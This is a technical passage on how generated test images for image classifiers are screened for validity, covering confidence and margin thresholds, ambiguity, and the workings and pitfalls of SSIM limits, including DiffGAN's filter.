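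Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues filled half of every training batch with noise images, adjusted each one to provoke high confidence, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on these images. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten classes, but on pictures from CIFAR-100 it stayed at 0.76. Malformed images from a generative model are probably more like those pictures than like noise, so this kind of training may do little to improve screening. It would also change the classifier under test, which a tester is rarely free to do.

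### How well confidence separates unfamiliar images

Real images still tend to receive higher confidence than unfamiliar ones, so confidence is informative. Researchers usually measure how informative it is with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A useless score has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier that had to separate its own test images from pictures of scenes, and 85% for an MNIST classifier with printed letters as the unfamiliar images. The average confidence on those letters was 0.92, so even a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted many of them.

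A second measure, closer to what a screen does, is the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. If the unfamiliar images fit none of the classifier's labels, this is the false acceptance rate when the screen falsely rejects 5% of real images.

Recent results on ImageNet suggest that confidence alone still lets many such images through:

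- *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 82%, with 60% of unfamiliar images passing.
- *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 85% for ResNet-50, with 51% passing. Its unfamiliar images came from sets that researchers consider far from ImageNet, which should make them relatively easy to detect.

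The two studies used different sets of unfamiliar images, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Some of the errors come from softmax itself, which discards the overall level of the scores. The energy score keeps it by taking the logarithm of exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K). Softmax returns the same probabilities for scores of 2, 1 and 0 as for −8, −9 and −10, but the energy scores are 2.4 and −7.6. A tester with access to the raw scores could calculate the energy score without running the classifier again. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the energy score reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed from 51% to 38%, and temperature scaling reduced it from 51% to 47%. The reduction from temperature scaling confirms that temperature affects how images rank against each other.

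Unfamiliar images from the same domain can be much harder to separate from familiar ones. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a ResNet's confidence had an AUROC of 89% for satellite images and 85% for medical images of the colon, but 74% for fashion and 66% for food. The best of the other scores, which included energy, reached only 67% for food. A generator trained on the classifier's training data also produces images from the same domain, so the food and fashion results may be a better guide to a screen's performance than tests with scenes or noise. However, these results involve real photographs, and malformed synthetic images may behave differently.

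### Filtering with the classifier under test

A minimum confidence threshold can reject valid images as well as accept invalid ones. A classifier can have low confidence because the image is malformed, or because the image is clear but the classifier has not learned to recognise it. The threshold removes both kinds, including the clear images that the tester is looking for.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used a classifier's confidence to separate the test images it labelled correctly from those it mislabelled, and obtained an AUROC of 97% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was lower, at 91%, when they separated MNIST digits from all the unfamiliar images in the study, so for the MNIST classifier, low confidence was a better sign of a misread digit than of an image that contained no digit.

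A made-up example shows what this does to a failure rate. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, people judge 900 of them valid, and the tester applies a minimum confidence of 0.9:

| Group | Images | Predicted class differs from intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, confidence at least 0.9 | 700 | 14 |
| Valid, confidence below 0.9 | 200 | 76 |
| Invalid, confidence at least 0.9 | 50 | 40 |
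| Invalid, confidence below 0.9 | 50 | 40 |

If every valid image shows its intended class, the classifier fails on 90 of the 900 valid images, or 10%. Among the 700 valid images that pass the screen, it fails on only 14, or 2%, because the screen removes the other 76 real failures. The tester, who does not know which images are valid, counts 54 failures among the 750 images that pass and reports a rate of 7.2%. This is fairly close to the true rate only because 40 of the 54 failures are on invalid images.

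The check on source images also requires the predicted class to match the intended one. If applied to this batch, it would remove all the remaining failures, and the measured failure rate would be zero however bad the classifier was. The procedure can still find failures later because it changes the images that pass. But it starts only from images that the classifier already handles well, so the program discards a clear "5" that the classifier reads as a "6" along with the malformed digits.

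The fault rates that Merabishvili and colleagues publish cannot show how often this happened. Each rate is the number of images that people accepted divided by the number of seeds sampled. On MNIST without truncation, for instance, 11 accepted images from 504 seeds gave 2.18%. A malformed seed affects the rate in the same way as a valid seed that the classifier misread at the start. To tell them apart, people would have to inspect some of the rejected seeds.

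The bias is likely to be worst when the test is meant to be difficult. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on generated images with increasing amounts of snow or an increasingly cartoon-like style. As the snow gets heavier, confidence may fall because the classifier handles snow badly or because the object has disappeared. To evaluate automatic filters for such images, the benchmark's creators asked people to label each one as "class", "partly class" or "not class". Labels like these let a tester count how many recognisable images a confidence limit would reject at each level of snow.

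### Screening only the seeds

One way to limit the bias is to apply the classifier only to the seed images and check the generated ones by other means. *XMutant* (2025), a generator that uses explanations of a classifier's decisions to guide its changes, first confirms that the classifier labels the seeds correctly. Human assessors and SelfOracle, a validator separate from the classifier, then check the images generated from them.

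Using only seeds that the classifier labels correctly is reasonable for a test of how it responds to change. If it already mislabels the seed, a later error reveals little about the effect of the change. Screening only the seeds also means that generated images stay in the test even when they are hard to classify. The tester should report the result as robustness around images the classifier can already label. Seeds that fail at the start should be counted separately, and people should check at least a sample of them, because every valid one is a classifier failure found without a search.

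The approach is safer with seeds from a labelled dataset. Someone has already assigned those images a class, so the classifier's prediction only has to match that label. A seed from a generative model has only the class that the program requested. If the classifier under test is the only check on such a seed, the screen also relies on that classifier to decide whether the seed is valid, and all the objections to confidence apply to the seed too.

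### Using other classifiers

A different classifier can do the screening instead. The tester keeps an image if this second classifier confidently gives it the intended class, whatever the classifier under test predicts. A valid "5" that only the classifier under test misclassifies then stays in the set. The tester can apply the same condition to the final image of a search, where the prediction of the classifier under test has changed by design. Because the second classifier returns a label, it can catch some images that have changed class. The validators used by Riccio and Tonella, which return no label, accepted 84% of all generated images, including some that had lost their expected label.

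The benefit of a second classifier depends on how differently the two classifiers fail. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values. They evolved images against one network and showed them to the other. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to 27% of the images on MNIST and 6% on ImageNet, so a second network of the same design would have caught most of them. Networks with different designs shared fewer errors. AlexNet gave the same label to 21% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17% of those evolved against AlexNet.

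Shared weaknesses can also cause false rejections. If the classifier under test and the screening classifier have the same training data, that data may lack examples of an unusual way to write a "5". The screening classifier would then reject the images that expose this gap in the classifier under test. A screening classifier trained on different data would be more independent, but harder to obtain.

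An ensemble averages the confidence of several classifiers, so one overconfident network has less influence, but the ensemble can still be fooled. Nguyen and colleagues ran their search against the average of three ImageNet networks and, after 4,000 generations, had unrecognisable images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Their search optimised against all three networks, however, and a test generator normally does not optimise against the classifiers that screen its images. For ordinary screening, the more practical drawbacks are that training and running several networks takes more compute, and that the ensemble rejects valid images that all its networks classify with low confidence.

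A tester could also fit a detector to examples of bad images, but its reported accuracy may not carry over to images from another source. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares how well detectors fitted to unfamiliar images perform on new images from the same dataset and on a dataset they have never seen. For a simple linear detector that used a network's internal features, AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% on ImageNet and from 94.5% to 74.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a score that needed no unfamiliar images for fitting did better, at 80.8%. The detectors had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. A validator fitted to one generator's malformed images could likewise fail on another's, so the tester would need human labels for images from both to measure its accuracy.

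## Output margin and the problem of boundary inputs

Sort the classes from most to least probable, so that p₁ is the highest probability in the classifier's output and p₂ the next. The margin is the gap between them:

margin(x) = p₁ − p₂

Like confidence, the margin comes from a single run of the classifier and needs no reference image. It differs from confidence in taking account of how the rest of the probability is shared out. These two ten-class outputs have the same confidence:

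| Output | Highest class | Next class | Other eight classes together | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between two classes | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Spread over all classes | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The split output suggests an image with features of two classes, such as a digit between a "5" and a "6". The spread output suggests some support for one class and no particular rival, which could result from a malformed digit or from a clear digit in an unfamiliar style.

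A minimum margin of 0.3 rejects the split output and accepts the spread one. A screen meant to remove unrecognisable images may need to do the opposite. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and by this measure the spread output, at 1.68, is more uncertain than the split output, at 0.76.

### When a margin condition adds anything

All the probabilities add up to 1, so p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁. It follows that

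margin ≥ p₁ − (1 − p₁) = 2p₁ − 1

An image with a confidence of at least 0.8 has a margin of at least 0.6. If p_min is 0.8, a margin threshold δ of 0.6 or less doesn't reject any image that the confidence condition accepts. In general, the margin condition has an effect only if δ is greater than 2p_min − 1.

A margin also guarantees some confidence. If the margin is at least δ, each of the other K − 1 classes has a probability of at most p₁ − δ. The total of 1 is then at most p₁ + (K − 1)(p₁ − δ), which gives

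p₁ ≥ (1 + (K − 1)δ) / K

With ten classes and a δ of 0.5, the confidence must be at least 0.55, which is exactly the case of the spread output. A high enough δ thus makes the confidence condition redundant instead. For ten classes, the limits are as follows:

| p_min | Margin condition has no effect if δ is at most | Confidence condition has no effect if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
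| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With only two classes, the margin equals 2p₁ − 1, so a threshold on the margin is always equivalent to a threshold on confidence. Because Merabishvili and colleagues did not publish p_min and δ, readers cannot tell whether one of their four screening criteria was redundant.

Even a well-chosen δ may change little, because accurate modern classifiers tend to concentrate their probability on two classes, and the more they do so, the more closely margin follows confidence. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used margin and confidence separately to rank test inputs by how likely the classifier was to mislabel them. They tested 18 settings, which were clean, corrupted and attacked versions of six datasets. The results for the two scores never differed by more than 0.3 points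 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### A low margin as a reason to keep an image

Boundary testing looks for images on which two classes have nearly equal probabilities. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, describe a later version of Mimicry that searches for them by minimising

|p_s − p_r| / (p_s + p_r)

Here p_s is the probability of the source class and p_r is the probability of the rival class, the classifier's second choice. When these are the two most probable classes, the numerator is the margin. The search therefore pushes the margin toward zero, while the screen requires it to be large.

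Merabishvili and colleagues avoid a direct contradiction by applying the minimum margin to source images and not to flipped ones. However, they report that lowering ψ sometimes raises the probability of rival classes that had little at ψ = 1, so a source image can pass with a wide margin and lose it once truncated. One passage of their procedure requires truncated images to pass the confidence and margin conditions again, but the listing for style mixing doesn't include this step.

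Test prioritisation also favours low margins. Its purpose is to save labelling work by putting the images that a classifier has probably got wrong at the front of the queue. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed the score

ξ = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

DeepGini is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the output distribution will differ. It is highest when all classes are equally probable. An output of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has a DeepGini score of 0.64 and a margin of 0, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has a score of 0.34 and a margin of 0.7. Both measures rank the tied output as more uncertain. They rank the ten-class outputs above in opposite orders, because DeepGini is 0.50 for the split output and 0.68 for the spread one.

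Feng and colleagues ordered the 10,000 MNIST test images by this score for a LeNet-5 classifier. They measured how early the misclassified images appeared, on a scale where 1 is the best possible order. Ordering by this score gave 0.984, while the best order based on neuron coverage gave 0.658.

The margin, also called the Prediction-Confidence Score, remains competitive. *TopoMap* (2025) lists it with DeepGini and entropy as a standard way to rank inputs. In the 18 settings Li and colleagues tested, only their own new method had a better average rank. On the four clean image datasets, ranking by margin scored 77 to 89 out of 100, where a random order scores about 50.

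The margin failed on some of the attacked images, which carry small changes designed to make the classifier err. In sets where half the images came from such attacks, it scored between 50 and 52 on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though the best possible score is also lower when errors are common. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) explain in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* that an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves a small margin, but a stronger one can push the classifier's confidence in the wrong class close to 100%.

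To catch unfamiliar inputs that the classifier still labels confidently, Li and colleagues combine an ambiguity score with a measure of how densely the training examples of the predicted class surround the input in the network's internal features. Their method scored 67 on the attacked Fashion MNIST set, compared with 52 for the output margin.

Prioritisation thus sends low-margin images to a reviewer first, whereas screening discards them unseen. The images in these experiments mostly had known labels, so a low margin indicated a probable error. In a generator's output, it can also indicate a malformed image. A reviewer can check which it is, so a tester with enough reviewers would do better to send low-margin images for review than to delete them.

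### Ambiguous to people or only to the classifier

Merabishvili and colleagues describe boundary testing as a search in regions of "near-ambiguity" and cite Weiss and colleagues for this. But Weiss and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from closeness to a classifier's boundary. They call an image x truly ambiguous if its true probability of belonging to class c, P(c | x), is above 0 for more than one class. The definition does not involve a classifier. In simple domains such as digits, an ambiguous image is one for which a well-informed person could defend more than one label.

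An image near the boundary may be truly ambiguous, but it may also clearly show one class or show none at all. Rejecting truly ambiguous images is reasonable in a test that needs one correct label, and these images also fail the requirement that a person can label a valid input confidently. Rejecting clear images, however, can discard the failures a tester wants to find. Weiss and colleagues point out that if the classifier's boundary lies outside the region of ambiguous images, the images between the two are clear and the classifier mislabels them. Retraining on these images should improve the classifier.

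To see how often the model's uncertainty matched their own, the researchers examined the 300 MNIST test images on which a standard classifier had the highest entropy, and considered only 18 potentially ambiguous. The rest were either invalid or ordinary digits that the classifier was uncertain about. These labels were the researchers' own judgement, and the test used entropy rather than output margin, but the result suggests that most uncertain predictions on real digits do not come from true ambiguity.

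Since real examples were so scarce, they built a generator, AmbiGuess, to make more:

1. For each pair of classes, train an autoencoder on images of those two classes only, so that no third class can lie between them in latent space.
2. During training, push the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them.
3. Sample latent vectors from the gap and turn them into images.
4. Use another part of the network to estimate the probability of each class, and keep a test image only if the two estimates differ by at most 0.25.

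This does not involve the classifier under test. The researchers reviewed 300 images per dataset and found few bad ones for MNIST, but they did not run an independent human study.

Classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images ranked the two classes that the generator had combined as the most probable pair for 95% of new ambiguous MNIST images. Classifiers trained only on ordinary images did so for 32% of the MNIST images and 14% of the Fashion MNIST images. An ordinary classifier therefore often fails to divide its probability between the two combined classes, so its margin is an unreliable guide to which labels a person might consider.

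Weiss and colleagues also tested 16 methods for separating ordinary images from difficult ones. For invalid images, they gave clothing to the digit classifiers and digits to the clothing classifiers. The table shows the AUROC of four methods, including MDSA, which measures how far the network's internal activations are from those of the predicted class's training images:

| Method | Ambiguous, MNIST | Invalid, MNIST | Ambiguous, Fashion MNIST | Invalid, Fashion MNIST |
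|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 96% | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| Confidence | 96% | 79% | 91% | 73% |
| Autoencoder | 62% | 100% | 53% | 49% |
| MDSA | 31% | 98% | 32% | 95% |

The output margin detected ambiguous images much better than invalid ones, which are the main target of a validity screen. The comparison favours the margin on ambiguous images because these classifiers had seen such images in training. The margin did far worse than MDSA on invalid images.

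People can disagree about what an image on a classifier's decision boundary shows. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used a diffusion model to generate digit images that either left one classifier undecided between two classes or made two classifiers disagree. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, and people's answers varied on more than half of the images. However, participants had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so some of the variation may come from images that showed no digit.

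The classifier's uncertainty hardly predicted which images people would disagree about. For a VGG network, the rank correlation between the entropy of its output and the entropy of people's answers was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The images were selected for being near a boundary, which may have lowered the correlation. But further training on human answers raised it to 0.74, so people's disagreement was largely predictable from the images.

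The human study by Weißl and colleagues found similar results for Mimicry. Mimicry's search had brought all the images close to a tie between two classes, yet people recognised some class in 97% of cases on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet. They saw the source class in 46% of cases and the rival class in 42% on MNIST, compared with 47% and 9% on CIFAR-10. The study used only ten images per dataset and about 20 respondents, so these figures are rough, but they are evidence against treating a margin near zero as a sign that an image is invalid.

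### Why the margin is not a distance between images

The margin is a difference between probabilities. It does not measure how much the pixels must change before the label changes, so an image with a margin of 0.1 is not necessarily closer to the boundary than one with a margin of 0.9. The same is true of the "boundary distance" that Weißl and colleagues report. They calculate it from the class probabilities alone, as the distance to a list with 0.5 for each of two tied classes. It is 0.08 for the split output above and 0.47 for the spread one.

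Changing the softmax temperature can change an image's margin without changing its distance from the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier has two classes whose scores for an image differ by 2.2. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.8. If the tester uses a temperature of 2, which divides the scores by 2, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the margin drops to 0.5. The boundary is where the scores are equal, so dividing both by 2 does not move it. Poor calibration therefore distorts the margin as well as the confidence.

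To estimate a distance, a tester also needs to know how quickly the gap between the scores closes as the image changes. For small changes, an approximation is

distance to the boundary ≈ (z₁ − z₂) / ‖∇(z₁ − z₂)‖

where z₁ and z₂ are the scores of the two leading classes, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which their gap changes per unit of L2 distance. If the gap is 2.2 and changes by 4.4 per unit, the boundary is about 0.5 away. If it changes by 0.22 per unit, the boundary is about 10 away. The margin is the same in both cases. The rate varies between images, so sorting images by margin need not sort them by distance.

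In practice, a source's output margin has some relation to its distance from the boundary. In the first Mimicry experiment, Abdellatif and colleagues found far fewer boundary images within the similarity limits when the source had a probability of exactly 1. But Mimicry reaches the boundary only through images that its generator can produce. An attack that changes pixels directly may find a much closer point on the boundary, even from a source with a margin near 1.

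## Structural similarity (SSIM) as a limit on change

The structural similarity index (SSIM) scores how alike two images are, and identical images score 1. Merabishvili and colleagues use a minimum SSIM of 0.95 to keep a test image close to its source.

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) designed SSIM to predict how people rate the quality of a damaged photograph. They wanted to improve on mean squared error, the average squared pixel difference, which can be the same for two kinds of damage that look very different. They altered a photograph of a boat in five ways that all gave nearly the same mean squared error. SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform change in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy compression. These scores match how the pictures look much better than mean squared error does.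 However, a minimum SSIM of 0.95 would reject four of the five, including the one with stretched contrast, whose quality Wang and colleagues consider very high.

Their main test used 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, which people rated from "Bad" to "Excellent". SSIM predicted these ratings better than the other measures tested. But the raters judged quality, and a photograph of buildings can lose all the detail in its roof tiles and still clearly show buildings. The test therefore gives no SSIM value below which an image becomes unrecognisable.

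### The formula

SSIM compares small square patches from the same position in both images. For each pair of patches, the program calculates the two mean brightnesses, μ₁ and μ₂, the two standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, and the covariance σ₁₂. The covariance is positive if pixels that are bright in one patch tend to be bright in the other. Three factors then compare brightness, contrast and structure:

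luminance = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

SSIM is the product of the three. Wang and colleagues set C₃ to half of C₂, which lets the last two factors merge:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of pixel values, prevent division by zero in black or uniform patches. For pixels from 0 to 1, they equal 0.0001 and 0.0009. Wang and colleagues call the values 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and report that other choices made little difference in their experiments.

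To score a whole image, the program moves an 11 by 11 pixel window across both images one pixel at a time, calculates SSIM at each position and averages the results. The pixel weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so pixels near the centre of the window count for more. The average can be negative if light and dark are reversed in much of the image.

### Three patches

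Suppose a patch has a mean brightness of 0.5, and a generator raises every pixel by 0.1. The contrast and structure factors stay at 1, and the luminance factor is (2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.0001) / (0.25 + 0.36 + 0.0001), or 0.98. SSIM is therefore still 0.98, even though anyone could see the change if the patches were side by side.

Two black patches have means, deviations and covariance of 0. Only the constants remain, and they cancel to give exactly 1.

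Now suppose one patch is black and the other is black with faint random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Before accounting for the noise's mean, the score is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0009), or 0.5. The noise also raises the mean, because pixels cannot be darker than black. A mean of 0.02 gives a luminance factor of 0.2, which lowers the score to 0.1.

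The same noise barely lowers the score on a patch with strong contrast. If the original patch has a standard deviation of 0.3, as it might where a white stroke crosses a black background, the score with the noise added is about 0.995. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, found this pattern in ordinary pictures too. SSIM values indicated large differences in dark areas where people would see little, and hardly any along strong edges, even when the noise was equally strong everywhere.

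The constants matter far more here than in the tests on photographs. If C₂ used 0.01 instead of 0.03, the noisy black patch would score 0.1 even before considering its mean.

### Images that are mostly background

Most of an MNIST image is black, so identical background can account for much of the average SSIM. If 75% of the windows contain only black in both images, they contribute 0.75 to the average. The windows containing the digit then need to average only 0.80 for the image to reach 0.95 (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80). A seemingly strict limit of 0.95 can therefore allow considerable change in the digit, the only part of the image that determines the label.

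By contrast, small changes in the background can lower SSIM sharply even when the digit is intact. Noise that lowers the score of the black windows to 0.5 would lower the whole image's score to about 0.63. Raising the background by one step out of 255 lowers those windows to 0.87 and the image to 0.90, so a legible digit fails because of a difference that nobody would notice. A strict SSIM limit could thus make the same mistake as the autoencoder in Riccio and Tonella's study, which rejected readable digits with faint background noise.

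The limit of 0.95 therefore allows a different amount of change to the object on each dataset. Garments in Fashion MNIST tend to fill more of the frame than digits do, and few CIFAR-10 photographs have a pure black background. On those datasets, the object has to stay closer to its source to reach the same average.

### Shifts, rotations and small strokes

Wang and colleagues assume that the two images are aligned. If a digit moves in one image, SSIM compares parts of its stroke with background in the other, although the digit still looks the same to a person.

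When a vertical white stroke, 3 pixels wide on black, moves sideways by one pixel, the SSIM score in an 11 by 11 window with equal weights is 0.54. When it moves by three pixels, so that the old and new positions no longer overlap, the score is −0.37. Even if 75% of an image's windows are black and score 1, an average of 0.54 in the others brings the image's score to 0.89, below the 0.95 limit. Rotation has a similar effect away from the centre, since turning a digit by 10 degrees moves a point 10 pixels from the centre by almost 2 pixels.

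A change that alters the label can lower SSIM less than moving the digit by one pixel. On a "5" with a nearly closed lower curve, filling a gap of two by two pixels may be enough to make a "6". In an equally weighted window with 24 white pixels, adding those four gives an SSIM of 0.89. An 11 by 11 window fits into a 28 by 28 image at 324 positions, and at most 144 of them include the gap. If none of those windows scores below 0.89, the image scores at least 0.953 and passes. This is only a rough estimate, because windows with fewer white pixels would lose more, but it shows that an SSIM threshold can accept an image that now shows a different digit while rejecting one in which the original digit has only moved by a pixel.

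False rejections caused by movement may be uncommon in the style-mixing search. The source and the blended image come from the same latent vector, so the object should stay roughly in place if the blend doesn't change the coarse layers. For generators that do move objects, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller describe CW-SSIM, a variant that applies the formula to wavelet coefficients, which are numbers that describe local patterns, instead of pixels. It tolerates small shifts and rotations better than SSIM does. They advise against using it for computer graphics, where a misplaced object is an error, but moving a digit one pixel to the left doesn't change which digit it is.

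### Colour

The standard SSIM formula uses only brightness, so programs usually convert a colour image to grey first. The common conversion adds roughly 0.3 of the red value, 0.6 of the green and 0.1 of the blue. Pure red and half-strength green both become a grey of 0.3, so their SSIM score is 1. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller reduced one colour component at a time until the score fell to about 0.99, at which point the difference was easy to see.

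Wang and colleagues found that including colour hardly changed their results, but they warned that this might not hold beyond compressed photographs. One way to include colour is to give brightness a weight of 0.8 and each of two colour channels 0.1. An image with unchanged brightness then still reaches 0.95 if both colour channels score only 0.75.

This weakness is less serious for a validity screen than the others. A green horse is still recognisable as a horse, so missing a colour change will seldom let through an unrecognisable image. The weakness matters more if the tester claims that the classifier failed after a barely visible change.

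### Window size and software

Wang and colleagues tested photographs of about 768 by 512 pixels, which they halved in each direction before comparing. An 11 by 11 window covers about 0.1% of a halved photograph but 15% of an MNIST image. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a smooth ramp from dark to light with its mirror image at several sizes. The structure factor was 0.86 for ramps 256 pixels wide, −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16 pixels, although the pattern was the same at every size. It fell because the window covers more of the slope in a smaller image. By the same formula, ramps 28 pixels wide, the width of an MNIST image, would score roughly −0.7.

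Shrinking the window is one remedy, but it also changes the share of windows that contain only background. The table gives the results for an idealised "1", a white stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels high near the middle of a black 28 by 28 image:

| Window | Positions | Windows with only black | Average the others need to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11, inside the image | 324 | 28% | 0.93 |
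| 7 × 7, inside the image | 484 | 59% | 0.88 |
| 11 × 11, with black padding around the image | 784 | 54% | 0.89 |
| 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 36 | 67% | 0.85 |

The 75% in the earlier example is therefore somewhat high for windows of these sizes, and thicker digits leave even less pure background. Even so, two programs that both apply a limit of 0.95 can allow different amounts of change to the digit.

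SSIM programs differ in these ways in practice. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares widely used programs at their default settings. Some use bell-curve weights and others equal weights, and FFmpeg, a common video tool, moves an 8 by 8 window in steps of 4 pixels. On one collection of 982 pictures, the rank correlation between SSIM and people's quality ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, depending on the program. On a collection of 3,000 pictures with more kinds of damage, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.76. Venkataramanan and colleagues attribute the best programs' higher correlations to the fact that they shrink large images before comparing them. That step has no effect on images as small as those in MNIST, but differences in windows and borders remain.

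Default settings also differ between the libraries a tester is likely to use. Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)* lists an 11-pixel window with bell-curve weights as the default. The default in scikit-image is a 7-pixel window, and 11 pixels applies only if the user asks for bell-curve weights, according to a copy of its code in Farmonaut's *structural similarity*. The scikit-image documentation, *skimage 0.17.2*, lists three settings that match those of Wang and colleagues, two of which differ from the defaults.

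Setting the pixel range, L, incorrectly can cause a worse error. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 but the program assumes a range of 255, C₁ becomes 6.5 and C₂ becomes 58.5, which are much larger than the other terms in the formula. An all-black image then scores 0.87 against an all-white one, and it would pass a limit of 0.95 against practically any digit. Merabishvili and colleagues do not specify the window, software or pixel range for their screen, so a reader who applies the same 0.95 limit may be running a different test.

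### DiffGAN's comparison with real images

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGAN*, use SSIM without a source image. Their generator searches for images on which two classifiers of similar accuracy disagree. It relies on a GAN, which consists of a network that makes images and a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. A genetic search repeatedly combines and alters latent vectors, favouring those whose images divide the classifiers and differ from the images already found. Neither goal rewards validity, so the program filters the output once the search has finished:

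1. The discriminator removes images that it classes as unrealistic.
2. For each remaining image, the program finds the most similar real image in the training set and calculates the SSIM between the two. It discards the generated image if the score is below 0.40.

To find the threshold, Aghababaeyan and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the trained GAN, calculated each one's SSIM with its closest training image and labelled it by hand as valid or invalid. They did this for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report that the invalid images consistently scored below 0.40. This threshold is therefore linked to human judgement, unlike the 0.95 limit. However, they do not report how many valid images also scored below 0.40, so the rate of false rejections is unknown.

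To measure the result, they drew random samples of 364 to 384 images for each generator and pair of classifiers, from searches that ran for two hours. Three evaluators labelled every image without knowing which generator had made it, and the majority decided. The comparison was with DRfuzz, which alters existing images and uses only a discriminator as its filter:

| Dataset and pair of classifiers | Valid, DiffGAN | Valid, DRfuzz |
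|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 1 | 91% | 82% |
| MNIST, pair 2 | 80% | 79% |
| MNIST, pair 3 | 90% | 81% |
| MNIST, pair 4 | 81% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 1 | 78% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 2 | 71% | 58% |

DiffGAN had the higher share every time, though by only one point for the second MNIST pair. Aghababaeyan and colleagues credit the SSIM filter with part of the difference. But the two tools also generate images differently, and the researchers did not run DiffGAN without the filter, so the comparison cannot show how much the filter contributed.

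The table also casts doubt on the threshold. If invalid images always scored below 0.40, almost none should have passed the filter, yet the evaluators rejected 9% to 29% of DiffGAN's images. This is possibly because the search favours images on which two classifiers disagree, and these may include more blends of two digits than the 1,000 images used to set the threshold. A blend can closely resemble a real example of either digit. The evaluators were instructed to count an even blend as invalid if they could not identify it as one digit.

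A separate round of labelling found far fewer invalid images among those that passed the filter. Aghababaeyan and colleagues sent a labelling company 1,200 DiffGAN images for each of the four MNIST pairs, this time from one-hour searches. The company's staff labelled each image as a digit from 0 to 9 or as "invalid". They marked 3 to 34 images per set as invalid, less than 3%, whereas the three evaluators had rejected 9% to 20% of the MNIST images. The difference may come from the question, since someone asked to choose a digit may pick the likelier of two blended digits instead of marking the image invalid.

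The choice of SSIM software also matters at a threshold of 0.40. A black image scores close to 0 in every window that contains part of the real digit and 1 in every other window. Compared with the idealised "1", with equal weights, it would score about 0.28 and fail if the 11 by 11 windows stay inside the image. With any of the other three arrangements in the table of windows, it would score between 0.54 and 0.67 and pass. DiffGAN's discriminator would probably reject a blank image first, but a tester who copied only the SSIM stage would not have that check.

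### Why 0.40 and 0.95 are not rival limits

DiffGAN's SSIM limit seems far more lenient than the one in the four-criterion screen, but the two are not directly comparable because they use different reference images. DiffGAN's score indicates whether the data contains anything like the generated image, while the score in the four-criterion screen indicates whether the image has changed little from one particular source.

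The two limits can't be swapped. If DiffGAN required an SSIM of 0.95, it would keep little except near-copies of its training images, because new handwriting rarely lines up with an existing example to within a pixel. If the four-criterion screen required only 0.40, a "5" could turn into an obvious "6" and still pass, because the two digits share most of their background and some of their strokes.

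The two comparisons also fail on different images. A barely altered smear passes the comparison with its source but may score poorly against every real image. A clear digit in an unusual position can be close to its source but far from all the training images. DiffGAN is particularly prone to this second problem because its GAN also learns from shifted, rotated and sheared copies of real images. If the filter compares generated images only with the unaltered originals, as the description suggests, it will give valid digits lower scores because of these transformations.

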